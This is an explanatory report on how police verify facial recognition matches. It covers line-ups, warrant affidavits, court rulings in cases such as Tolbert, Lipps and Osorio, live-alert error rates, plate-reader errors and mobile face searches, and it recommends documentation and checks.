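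Other differences suggest that the study may overstate the risk of a witness picking the look-alike. The researchers searched with a clear mugshot, so the look-alike resembled the target's actual face. A search with a dark or blurred frame may return somebody who resembles the image more than the culprit, and a witness who saw the culprit in good light might easily reject that person. The study also didn't have an examiner choose among the candidates, but Argueta and colleagues doubt that using one would change the conclusion, because everyone near the top of a list from a large gallery looks like the culprit.

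The experiment also had no staged crime. Students who have studied photographs of a face for several minutes may remember it much better than somebody who has just been robbed. Some students may also have found the faces harder to recognise because people are more accurate with faces of their own ethnic group, but the researchers did not record the students' ethnicity. Real witnesses do make many mistakes. Kovera cites records of nearly 17,000 witnesses, in which almost 40 per cent of those who picked anybody picked a filler.

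### The case for line-ups, and the need for prior suspicion

Investigators have good reasons to want a line-up. A witness may have watched the culprit for half an hour, heard him speak and seen him from several sides, while the software had one frame. Some offences leave no fingerprints, payment or phone record, so a witness may be the only source police have. Even at 2.7, a pick is some evidence, and in four out of five line-ups with the closest look-alikes, the students did not pick the innocent man.

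Tarrant reports that the detective in Williams's case believed a lead plus a witness's pick was enough for an arrest. The detective whom Woodruff sued also argued that an eyewitness had supported probable cause. Both detectives treated the pick as a second, separate reason for suspicion. The arithmetic above does not support this view when the search was large and the prior odds were poor, because the pick mostly confirms that the software found somebody who looks like the culprit.

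Psychologists who study witnesses recommend that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect a person of the specific crime before putting that person in a line-up. This is one of nine recommendations that six researchers, including Kovera, published in 2020. The recommendations come from the American Psychology-Law Society, which is Division 41 of the American Psychological Association, though they are often attributed to the association itself. According to a release on Newswise, they align with positions the association has taken in court briefs. The American Law Institute, which drafts model legal principles, similarly calls for "a substantial basis to believe that the suspect committed the crime".

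This is because fewer innocent people then face the risk of a mistaken pick. Suppose that quick checks on the 390 names in the poorer example removed two-thirds of the innocent people and none of the offenders. Even with witnesses no more accurate than before, line-ups would then produce 49 right picks and 20 wrong ones, and 71 per cent of the people picked would be guilty instead of 45 per cent.

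A face match can arguably count as evidence-based suspicion. With a sharp image, current software and a strict threshold, it can be right more than nine times in ten, which is probably better than many of the hunches that have put people in line-ups. Kovera's view that a search of a driver's licence database gives a low prior probability of guilt fits Williams's dark picture of a man in a hat, but it would not fit every search. However, police seldom know how likely it is that the culprit was in the gallery, so they usually cannot tell a strong match from a weak one. Even when the match is strong, a line-up mostly tests the same likeness again. Detroit's rules and a new Indiana law both require other evidence before a line-up based on a face match.

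### What a sound line-up after a search would need

The investigator should have independent evidence on file before arranging the line-up, and the witness must have seen the culprit. In Williams's case, a security consultant who had not been in the shop viewed the six photographs. She had watched the video and compared a still from it with the photographs while she chose, so she was another reviewer of the same images. Kovera describes an experiment in which people compared a live person in front of them with ten photographs of others, and 38 per cent still picked one.

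A real witness can also lose this independence. Police should interview witnesses and write down their descriptions before showing them anything, and should keep the probe image and the candidate's photograph away from them. They should not repeat a line-up with the same suspect, because the face may look familiar from the earlier one.

The suspect's photograph should have been taken as close to the date of the offence as possible. According to Argueta and colleagues, Woodruff's line-up used an old driver's licence picture although a newer one existed.

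Good fillers are harder to find. In principle, they should resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does, and police could use the same software to find them. But Bergold and Heaton (2018), in *Does filler database size influence identification accuracy?*, found that witnesses made fewer correct identifications and picked more fillers when the fillers came from larger databases. Picking a filler doesn't put anybody in jail, but it may let a guilty suspect go free. Police also can't use the next five people on the candidate list, because a filler has to be somebody they know is innocent, and one of those five could be the culprit.

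Nobody in the room during a photo line-up should know which photograph shows the suspect. Officers can influence a witness without meaning to, for example by leaning forward when the witness pauses over the suspect's picture. In an experiment Kovera reports, the odds that a witness who picked the suspect was correct were twice as high when the officer running the line-up did not know who the suspect was. In the Williams case, the detective who suspected Williams stayed in the room.

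Police should tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the line-up, and should not mention the software. In another experiment that Kovera cites, students who had seen a staged act of vandalism viewed a line-up without the vandal. When the instructions suggested that he was present, 78 per cent picked somebody, compared with 33 per cent when the instructions said that he might not be. Williams's "witness" received this warning, but she already knew that face recognition had produced a suspect, and research suggests that the warning works less well when a witness knows that.

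Police should record the whole procedure on video, including how long the witness took and how sure they were immediately afterwards. In the studies Kovera reviews, accurate picks were usually quick. The cutoff that best separated them from slower, inaccurate picks was never more than 36 seconds, and the consultant took seven minutes.

A witness's confidence needs more caution. In one study, 40 per cent of witnesses who were at least 90 per cent sure were wrong. High confidence is a good guide to accuracy only if the line-up has a single suspect who does not stand out, the witness has been told that the culprit may not be present, and an officer who does not know which person is the suspect runs the procedure and records the witness's confidence at once. After a face search, police can meet all of these conditions except perhaps the most important, that the suspect does not stand out. The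 software selected him because he looks like the culprit, so he may stand out to the witness, who remembers the culprit's face, even if the six photographs look fair to everyone else.

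## Passing a match to another agency and to a judge

The person who runs a face search can see how poor the picture was and who else came up, but a judge who signs a warrant weeks later can see this only if somebody writes it down. The name may pass through two or three agencies before it reaches the judge, and the doubts about it tend to get lost along the way. Lungu and Johnson (2026), in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, describe a similar loss in police software generally. They write that when software flags a possible threat, people stop asking how certain the result is and start deciding how to respond.

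### From "likely match" to "identification"

Court papers from a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, show what happened to the doubt about a facial recognition match as it was passed on. Blake Story was shot dead there in February 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, the killer's face was not visible on video, but several days later police noticed a man on another camera with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk. They sent his picture to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which shares data among police agencies. The centre searched for him with Clearview AI's software and got eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

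Clearview printed a warning on every page of the results that they were only investigative leads and that police must verify them independently. The centre's email called Tolbert a "likely match" because of "similar facial features", according to a brief that the ACLU and other groups filed in the case in April 2026. The detective then applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat. In his affidavit, the sworn statement the judge relies on, he wrote that police had "received an identification of the, as of yet, unidentified male suspect". He did not mention the software, the other people it had returned or the warning.

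The case against Tolbert also depended on two separate judgements. The man on the second camera had to be the killer, and Tolbert had to be that man. A better face search could have improved only the second judgement. If each judgement had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that both were right would be 64 per cent.

### The Angela Lipps case

In Fargo, North Dakota, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. Fargo's police have no face recognition software of their own. Police in neighbouring West Fargo supplied a match to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

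Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective on the case, looked at Lipps's social media and driver's licence. He concluded that she matched the suspect in "facial features, body type and hairstyle and color", according to *AI Algorithms Lead to Series of False Arrests*, an opinion column in The Western Journal. According to the column, nobody from the Fargo police called her before the warrant. Prosecutors found probable cause and charged her with four counts of theft and four of misusing personal information. On 14 July 2025, US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children.

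Lipps spent the next 108 days in a Tennessee jail, and reports give different reasons. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* says she was held as a fugitive from North Dakota. SocialMag, which draws on a report of her later lawsuit, says she was held for alleged probation violations in old, unrelated cases. Both may be true, since a jail can hold somebody on two grounds at once. The marshals arrested her on the Fargo charges, so the match led to the arrest either way. If the probation claim comes from her own lawsuit, it is probably correct, because her lawyers had no reason to invent a claim that weakens her case for damages. It may then account for part of the 108 days, though how much is unclear.

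The authorities then moved her to the county jail in Fargo, where she could not pay the $100,000 bail. Jay Greenwood, her lawyer there, asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee, some 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud. She left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days in custody, which some reports round up to six months. By then she had lost her house, her car and her dog because she couldn't pay her bills from jail. The dismissal of her case left prosecutors free to charge her again if they found more evidence.

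Early reports assumed that West Fargo had searched with a frame from the banks' security video. SocialMag reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said the picture came from the fake identity card and his detectives should have noticed the difference. A fraudster can put anybody's photograph on a card, so even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured. Heck still had to establish that this person was the woman in the bank. Lipps's lawsuit alleges that her build, face and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video. Zibolski also admitted that his department should have sent the case to the state's intelligence centre instead of relying on West Fargo's tool, and said it should no longer use that tool.

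Lipps sued Fargo and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint alleges that police treated the face recognition result as probable cause without corroborating evidence, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). In its answer that November, the city denied that Heck had presented her as positively identified, failed to investigate further, or misrepresented the results, Biometric Update reports. It conceded that the Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it. The city and Heck also claim immunity and argue that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties outside the city's control.

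Agencies at both ends of a handover now use that last argument. The Pinellas sheriff's office, which supplies search results, blames the officer who acts on them. Fargo police, who received a result, emphasise that other agencies ran the search, and their chief pointed out that prosecutors had approved the charges. A written handover would at least show what each party knew.

### What to put in the note and the application

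The agency that runs the search should send a note with the name, and the investigator should carry its contents into the warrant application.

| Subject | In the handover note | In the warrant application |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Its source and date, whether it is the original file, and what blurs or hides the face | The same, and why police think the person in it committed the offence |
| System and gallery | The software, its version, and the number and kind of images it searched | That software proposed the name, and from how large a collection |
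| Rank and score | Both, with the threshold and the false match rate if the agency knows it | The same, with a statement that the score is not the probability of a match |
| Other candidates | How many people came up, and why the reviewer rejected them | How many people came up |
| Reviewer's conclusion | Same person, different people or inconclusive, with the features for and against | The conclusion in the reviewer's own words |
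| Contrary evidence | Any difference between the faces that the reviewer cannot explain | Everything known that points away from the suspect, such as a distant home or an alibi |
| Independent evidence | "None known", if that is the case | What links the suspect to the offence without the match |

The size of the gallery matters more than an investigator might expect. Clearview advertises more than 70 billion images. At one false match in 100 million comparisons, the simple formula used earlier gives an average of 700 false matches per search. The real number could be very different, since many of those images show the same people and Clearview's software may not follow the formula. Even so, a judge who is told that a candidate ranked first among 70 billion internet images should be more cautious than one who is told only that the candidate ranked first.

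A full note can also bias the next reviewer towards the score or the first reviewer's answer. The receiving agency should therefore have its own reviewer compare the images and record a conclusion before reading the rest of the note.

The last two rows are the easiest for an investigator to skip because filling them in can expose a weak case. Robert Dillon's lawyers allege in the ACLU's complaint that the investigator left out contrary evidence he already had. If the only evidence besides the match is a photo line-up built around it, the independent evidence row should read "none".

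In the Cleveland case, the detective could have replaced his one sentence about an identification with something like this:

> The Fusion Center used face recognition software to search for a man filmed several days after the shooting. The software returned at least eight photographs of more than one person, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert. The centre called Tolbert a likely match, but the software company warns that its results are only leads. The killer's face is not visible on the video. I believe the filmed man is the killer because his build, hair, clothing and walk are similar.

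This takes five sentences instead of one, and a judge who reads it may well refuse to sign. The detective might have had a better argument that did not depend on the man's name. Police had seen the filmed man go in and out of a three-storey apartment building, and prosecutors now say that the door he used leads only to Apartment 1. If so, the door linked him to that apartment, whoever he was. But, as the ACLU points out, the detective left this out of the affidavit, so the supposed identification was the only link to Apartment 1 that the judge could see.

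### When an officer misleads the judge

The Fourth Amendment requires searches and arrests by US police to be reasonable, which ordinarily means that police need a warrant and probable cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), if an officer gets a warrant with a statement that he knows is false, or makes with reckless disregard for the truth, a court strikes the statement out and decides whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. If it does not, the warrant is invalid, and prosecutors generally cannot use what police found. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so.

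Courts have applied the same reasoning to human witnesses. In *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a Pennsylvania case that the ACLU cites, an officer wrote that a witness had "recognized" a suspect, when the witness had said only that the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the man who threw a punch. A federal court held that the officer had misleadingly turned a tentative identification into a definite one. Tolbert's case involved a very similar change, from "likely match" to "identification".

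In January 2025 the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, suppressed the evidence from Tolbert's flat, including what police say is the murder weapon. Biometric Update reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause by itself. Prosecutors appealed, writing that the ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", according to Boing Boing's *Cleveland cops ruin murder case by using AI to get search warrant* (2025). If Tolbert is guilty, the detective's wording may prevent his conviction.

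In *State v. Tolbert* (2025), the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the trial court's decision to suppress the evidence and sent the case back. The trial judge had made no findings on whether the detective's false statements were intentional, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and prosecutors brought a second appeal, which was still pending when the ACLU filed its brief in April 2026.

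The trial court also relied on Clearview's warning that nobody may use its results in a court filing. This is a weaker reason to throw out the evidence, because warrant applications can normally include information that would be inadmissible at trial, and prosecutors dispute that the warning applies to them. The argument about the misleading sentence does not depend on the warning.

A prosecution can continue on independent evidence after a court rejects the match. In Minnesota, Gerald Archambault was accused of taking a television from a clinic during the unrest of May 2020. An analyst ran a still from the clinic's video through face recognition software, received 20 booking photographs and judged that Archambault was possibly the man. In September 2024 Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the face recognition evidence because neither the software nor the analyst's process reliably produced accurate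 results. He let the prosecution continue because police had an independent tip naming Archambault.

### Why Osorio's lawsuit survived and Woodruff's did not

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit also concerns what a detective told a judge. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a fake Texas driver's licence, and a camera filmed his uncovered face. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through software that returned a mugshot of Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer attributed the mugshot to unspecified investigative tools and wrote that the man in it matched the man on the video. Pictures in the court file show two Black men with facial hair but different head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions.

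Officers arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. (ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, but Diario Judicial's exact date is more likely to be right.) Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith, of the federal court in eastern Kentucky, allowed Osorio's claims for false arrest and malicious prosecution to proceed. He wrote that police may not arrest somebody on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, unless he got it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the judge about something that mattered. Only the mugshot comparison and the vague reference to tools connected Osorio with the bank. Kilmer's department had a policy that a face match could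 not establish probable cause without more investigation, so he had notice that he needed to do more.

Kilmer cited an earlier case in which an officer did not have to verify information before making an arrest. Meredith answered that the information in that case came from an FBI file and that nobody had accused the officer of misleading a judge.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no court had ruled against relying solely on face recognition for probable cause. Meredith found that earlier rulings against unreliable evidence and reckless false statements were enough to clearly establish the right, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem even without them. To illustrate, he described a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by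 and then seeks a warrant for one of them based on its answer.

The comparison is unfair, as Meredith partly concedes, because a match from a good search is usually right, while the toy's answers are random. But Kilmer gave the judge who issued the warrant none of the information needed to tell a strong match from a weak one, so the analogy is a better criticism of his application than of face recognition.

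Porcha Woodruff lost a similar lawsuit against a Detroit detective in August 2025. Software had matched her with a woman on video from a petrol station, and a carjacking victim then picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Judge Judith Levy ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Levy also said the detective was not immediately aware of evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice.

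Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal. The ACLU still cited the ruling in April 2026 and did not mention any change by a higher court, which lawyers would normally note.

Levy did not trust face recognition any more than Meredith did. She wrote that searches with today's technology "may be fundamentally unreliable", and according to the ACLU, even the detective conceded that a match alone was not probable cause. The main difference was that the victim in Levy's case had made an identification, while Kilmer had no witness. The cases were also at different stages, since Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, while Levy ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Kilmer may still win immunity if the evidence supports him.

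Together, the rulings could encourage detectives to add a line-up to a face match because it may help protect them from a lawsuit, even if the software chose the suspect and the witness's pick adds little evidence. Osorio's case could not test this because it had no line-up. Neither judge decided how likely a match must be to be right, or how much other evidence police need. Both are trial judges, so other courts do not have to follow them.

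Lipps's case looks closer to Osorio's, since the reports mention no witness who picked her out. Heck himself compared her pictures with the suspect, and Fargo may argue that this corroborated the match. Kilmer had made the same kind of comparison, though, and Meredith still treated the match as uncorroborated. But North Dakota is in a different federal appeals circuit, and Fargo disputes Lipps's account of what Heck told the judge.

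### What the defence needs to see

Tolbert's lawyers could challenge the warrant only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search. One of them, Brian Fallon, says in News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* that he found the warning when he finally received the results. According to the ACLU, a 2024 Washington Post report on records from more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the facial recognition software.

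Prosecutors in the United States must give the defence evidence that favours the accused, a duty known as the Brady rule. In *State v. Arteaga*, which a New Jersey appeal court decided in 2023, lawyers argued over how the rule applies to face recognition. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police must disclose their use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*. The defence is entitled to the software's name, developer and performance figures, the databases searched, every version of the probe image and any candidates returned, but not to the source code.

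Stopping there is sensible in most cases. An expert with the original image and the full candidate list can check whether police edited the picture, compare the faces again and look for a better candidate, none of which requires the code. The expert can do little if the agency that ran the search has thrown away the results, as the analyst did in Archambault's case.

Defence lawyers also need to know the order in which police ran their searches. After a shooting in Washington, D.C., in June 2026, police used Clearview to search for a man seen on security video, then searched their own mugshots with the image it returned. The second search led them to Marquis Foster, and the victim picked him from a line-up. A judge told prosecutors to explain the process to Foster's lawyer. Foster may be guilty, but a jury that hears of two searches and a witness could easily count three independent identifications,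 even though the second search used the first one's result and the line-up followed from both.

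## Verifying live alerts and record hits during a stop

A live alert leaves no time for a warrant application or a careful second review, because an officer has to stop the person walking past the camera within a minute or so or lose them in the crowd. People compare faces less accurately when hurried, but unlike a detective working from a video still, the officer can look at the person, hear their explanation and see their documents before doing anything serious.

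### From the alert to the end of the stop

Two people should judge a live alert, one at the screen and one in the street. The Home Office's *IE LFR SOP V2.0*, the procedure for British immigration enforcement teams, gives these jobs to an operator and an "engagement officer".

The operator compares the camera's picture of the passer-by with the watchlist photograph. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* tells officers to consider how similar the images are, the similarity score, and environmental and technical factors, which would include poor light or a bad camera angle. The score should count least, because every alert has already passed the score threshold. If the frame is too poor to compare, the operator should dismiss the alert.

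The officer on the street should look at both images and then at the person before walking over, because height, build and age are much easier to judge in person. An officer who hears "that's him" over the radio will tend to agree, so the operator should say only that there is a possible match, and the officer should be free to let the person walk on.

If the officer still sees a likeness after checking, they ask the person who they are. Under the Western Australian rules, an alert alone does not justify an arrest or the use of any other police power, so the stop begins as a conversation.

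| Who checks | What they can see | What should end the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The camera frame, the watchlist photograph and the score | A clear difference between the faces, or a frame too poor to compare |
| Officer, before approaching | Both images and the person | The wrong height, build or age, or a missing scar or tattoo |
| Officer, during the conversation | The person's answers and documents | Proof of another identity that the officer can verify |
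| Officer or control room, once identity is settled | The current police or court record | A cancelled warrant, or an entry that gives no power to arrest |

These judgements depend on training. In an audit reported in November 2026, Britain's data protection regulator found that London's Metropolitan Police did not refresh its training in live face recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

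### One false alert in 153,000 faces, or one in 32 alerts

Western Australia's police tested live cameras from June to October 2026. Eurasia Review reports that an early update gave 905,000 faces scanned, 209 alerts and eight incorrect alerts. The force advertised an error rate of 0.0009 per cent, which is the number of incorrect alerts as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.8 per cent.

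The police have since replaced those figures with final ones: 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force again divides the incorrect alerts by the number of faces, which gives 0.00065 per cent, or one in about 153,000. Dividing them by the total number of alerts gives 3.1 per cent, or one in 32.

The first figure is useful to somebody deciding whether to walk past the van, because it gives the risk that the system will wrongly pick them out. An officer looking at an alert needs the second, because the 1.38 million people who caused no alert are no longer relevant. Neither figure measures how many people on the watchlist walked past without causing an alert. Police could measure this by putting volunteers on the list and sending them past the cameras.

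In a trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The rate of false alerts per face was lower than Western Australia's, but the share of alerts that were false was 100%, from a single alert. Both forces used the same NEC software. The number of false alerts depends mostly on how many people pass the camera, while the number of true alerts depends on how many of those people are on the list, and hardly any at the stations seem to have been.

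The Metropolitan Police gets far more true alerts. The table's London row for 2026 adds up the individual deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The row for the previous period combines figures from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025).

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts | Arrests |
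|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | 122 |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 962 |
| London, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | About 4.6 million | About 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% | About 1,500 |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% | None |

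London's low share of false alerts depends partly on how the force counts unconfirmed ones. Police never confirmed the person's identity in about 50 of the 2026 alerts, and the force recorded all of these as "true alerts unconfirmed" and none as unconfirmed false alerts. If all of them were false, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6 to about 2.3 per cent. Most were probably correct, since most confirmed alerts were, but unconfirmed alerts are weak evidence of accuracy.

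Individual deployments can also do worse than the average. On 3 August the cameras in Cricklewood produced six alerts from 3,500 faces, and one alert was false. The Metropolitan Police gives the day's false alert rate as 0.028 per cent, which is a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate was one in six. One deployment can't establish a rate, but it is a reason for officers to judge each alert afresh.

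In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were black. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, at least eight of ten random mistakes would fall on black people about 5 per cent of the time, and if a third were, about 0.3 per cent of the time.

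Officers spoke briefly to six of those ten people and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Human review may have prevented those four stops, or officers may have failed to reach the people in time.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old black community worker, near London Bridge after facial recognition cameras matched him with a picture of his brother. The brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed*.

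In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Thompson says that he cooperated but that his passport and bank cards did not convince the officers. They repeatedly asked for his fingerprints, examined him for scars and tattoos, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to be fingerprinted. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says in *Facial recognition fight* that the stop lasted over 20 minutes, but had earlier said almost 30.

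The officers had some reason for their doubts, because a wanted man might carry his brother's passport. Innocent people who are flagged are also harder to believe when a system's alerts are usually right. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90 per cent of innocent people but only 1 per cent of wanted people could show a convincing document in another name. In Western Australia, where 283 alerts were right for every nine that were wrong, such a document would cut the chance that an alert was right from 97 to 26 per cent. At London's 2026 rate, the chance would still be about 65 per cent.

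The officers therefore needed a better check, and a call to the detective on the brother's case might have provided one. The file presumably listed Thompson as the victim and might have recorded that he was the suspect's brother, which would have explained the likeness. Thompson's refusal to give fingerprints was weak evidence that he was the suspect, since an innocent person may well refuse too.

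Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court, which dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the judges considered only a revised policy adopted in September 2024, more than six months after the stop. They found that it set clear enough limits on where, why and against whom police may use the cameras.

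The court did not find that officers treated Thompson properly. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. For example, the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty. The force has paid Thompson a settlement, and he announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal.

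### Asking the agency that entered the record

American police had to solve a similar problem long before live face recognition. Agencies across the country enter records of stolen cars, missing people and outstanding warrants into the FBI's National Crime Information Center. An officer at the roadside can search it in seconds, but the record may be months old and come from a department 1,000 miles away.

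To confirm a hit, the officer's agency sends a message to the agency that entered the record and has the original file. That agency checks whether the warrant or theft report is still active and whether the description fits the person or car the officer has found. It also says whether it will collect the person, because it may not want to pay to bring someone across the country over a minor charge. Agencies that enter records must be able to answer at any hour.

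This check is well designed for time pressure because the officer doesn't have to judge a distant agency's paperwork, and the clerk who answers can look up a few specific facts instead of deciding whether two faces look alike. It catches warrants that a court has withdrawn, cars that have gone back to their owners, and typing errors that show up when the clerk compares the entry with the file.

A confirmation request can't catch a mistake in the file itself. When guards at an Oklahoma military base found the warrants for Kimberlee Williams, Maryland's police did want her, so they would have truthfully confirmed the warrants. The error was in the face match that led to them. Confirmation also can't catch the error when a warrant names someone whose identity a criminal has stolen.

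Live face recognition could use a similar call. The watchlist entry would include the phone number of an officer who knows the case and can say at once whether the listed person has, for example, a tattoo or a twin brother. The call would take a few minutes and could shorten a stop like Thompson's.

### Plate readers and armed stops

A plate reader can misread a character and match an innocent driver's plate to a stolen one. It can also read every character correctly but miss the state, which matters because two states may issue the same number. Or it may work from an outdated list of wanted vehicles and flag a car that police have already returned to its owner. Hit confirmation deals well with outdated lists, but only if officers wait for the answer before they draw their guns.

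Denise Green's case in San Francisco shows how police can confirm a stolen-vehicle record for the wrong license plate. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a patrol car misread a 3 on her plate as a 7. The photograph was too blurred for the officers to read, so they radioed in the machine's reading. A dispatcher confirmed that the number belonged to a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a grey GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

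A sergeant then pulled up behind Green at a red light, where he could have read her plate, but he did not check the full number. Officers ordered her out of the car at gunpoint, handcuffed her, and held her for up to 20 minutes. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful, and the city later settled for $495,000.

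The dispatcher correctly said the truck was stolen, but nobody had confirmed that the car in front of the officers had the truck's plate. An officer has to read the plate first, including the state, and compare the vehicle's make and colour with the record. If it is too dark to read the plate, the officer can follow the car until the next street light.

A similar check would have spared Brittney Gilliam and four girls in her family from being ordered out of her car at gunpoint in Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020. Police acted because the car's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana, but her car had Colorado plates. The city agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million.

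### Face searches from an officer's phone

US immigration officers can now photograph someone in the street and search government records with an app called Mobile Fortify. This is riskier than a live alert because the officer begins without a specific wanted person in mind, and the app searches a far larger collection than a watchlist of a few thousand people.

Officers may also have had the wrong instructions. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in October 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had told him an apparent face match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was a US citizen. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration, but if he reported the officials accurately, they gave the match more weight than the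 birth certificate when they should have given it less. A birth certificate may be forged or belong to somebody else, so the officer should check it, but it is independent of the face search.

During an immigration operation in Oregon in late 2025, officers scanned a detained woman twice and the app returned two different names. Both were wrong, the news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 from court testimony. The officers should have recognised the mistake at once, because at least one of the names had to be false and they had no good reason to rely on either.

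In Britain, the Metropolitan Police is testing phone searches more cautiously, limiting a six-month trial to a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles. They may use the search to help identify somebody, or to assess whether a detained person poses a risk to themselves or others. A small trial lets the force count mistakes before thousands of officers have the app.

### A wrongful stop or a missed offender

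Police argue that without live cameras, a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that a pilot in Croydon, south London, led to the arrests of a man wanted for rape and a woman who had avoided court for more than 20 years. According to Jacques, more than a quarter of the 962 arrests the Metropolitan Police made using live cameras in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls.

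Live alerts have also done less damage than retrospective searches. London police made about 88 arrests for every confirmed false alert in 2026. Commissioner Mark Rowley said there were 12 false alerts in 2025 and that none led to an arrest, according to Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition*. Someone stopped because of a false alert can usually correct the mistake on the spot, whereas Angela Lipps had no chance to do so before police in another state obtained a warrant for her arrest.

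The wider benefits are less certain. Recorded crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot from the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Crime might have fallen anyway, and a comparison with similar town centres that had no cameras would be better evidence. Arrest counts also don't measure convictions. Of more than 2,100 people arrested since the start of 2024, over 1,400 (about two in three) had been charged or cautioned by April 2026.

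Time lost is a poor measure of the harm done when a false alert leads to someone being threatened with arrest in public, especially if the mistakes fall mainly on one ethnic group. If all 17 confirmed false alerts in London in 2026 had led to a 20-minute stop, innocent people would have lost less than six hours in total, and most people would accept that to catch even one rapist. But that total leaves out the millions of people police scanned without suspecting them of anything. Many people on a watchlist are also not violent, so the benefit of a stop is often smaller than catching a rapist.

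*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where police officers, community representatives and academics considered live face recognition in small groups. All three groups that returned a rating called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Most participants came through a network working on racial bias in policing, so they were probably more alert to the dangers than most officers.

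The balance of harms justifies a short conversation after both the operator and the officer have checked an alert, but not an arrest, or a long detention after the person has offered evidence that police could verify with a phone call. Because officers may draw their guns when they stop a car over a plate hit, they have to do most of the checking before they pull it over.

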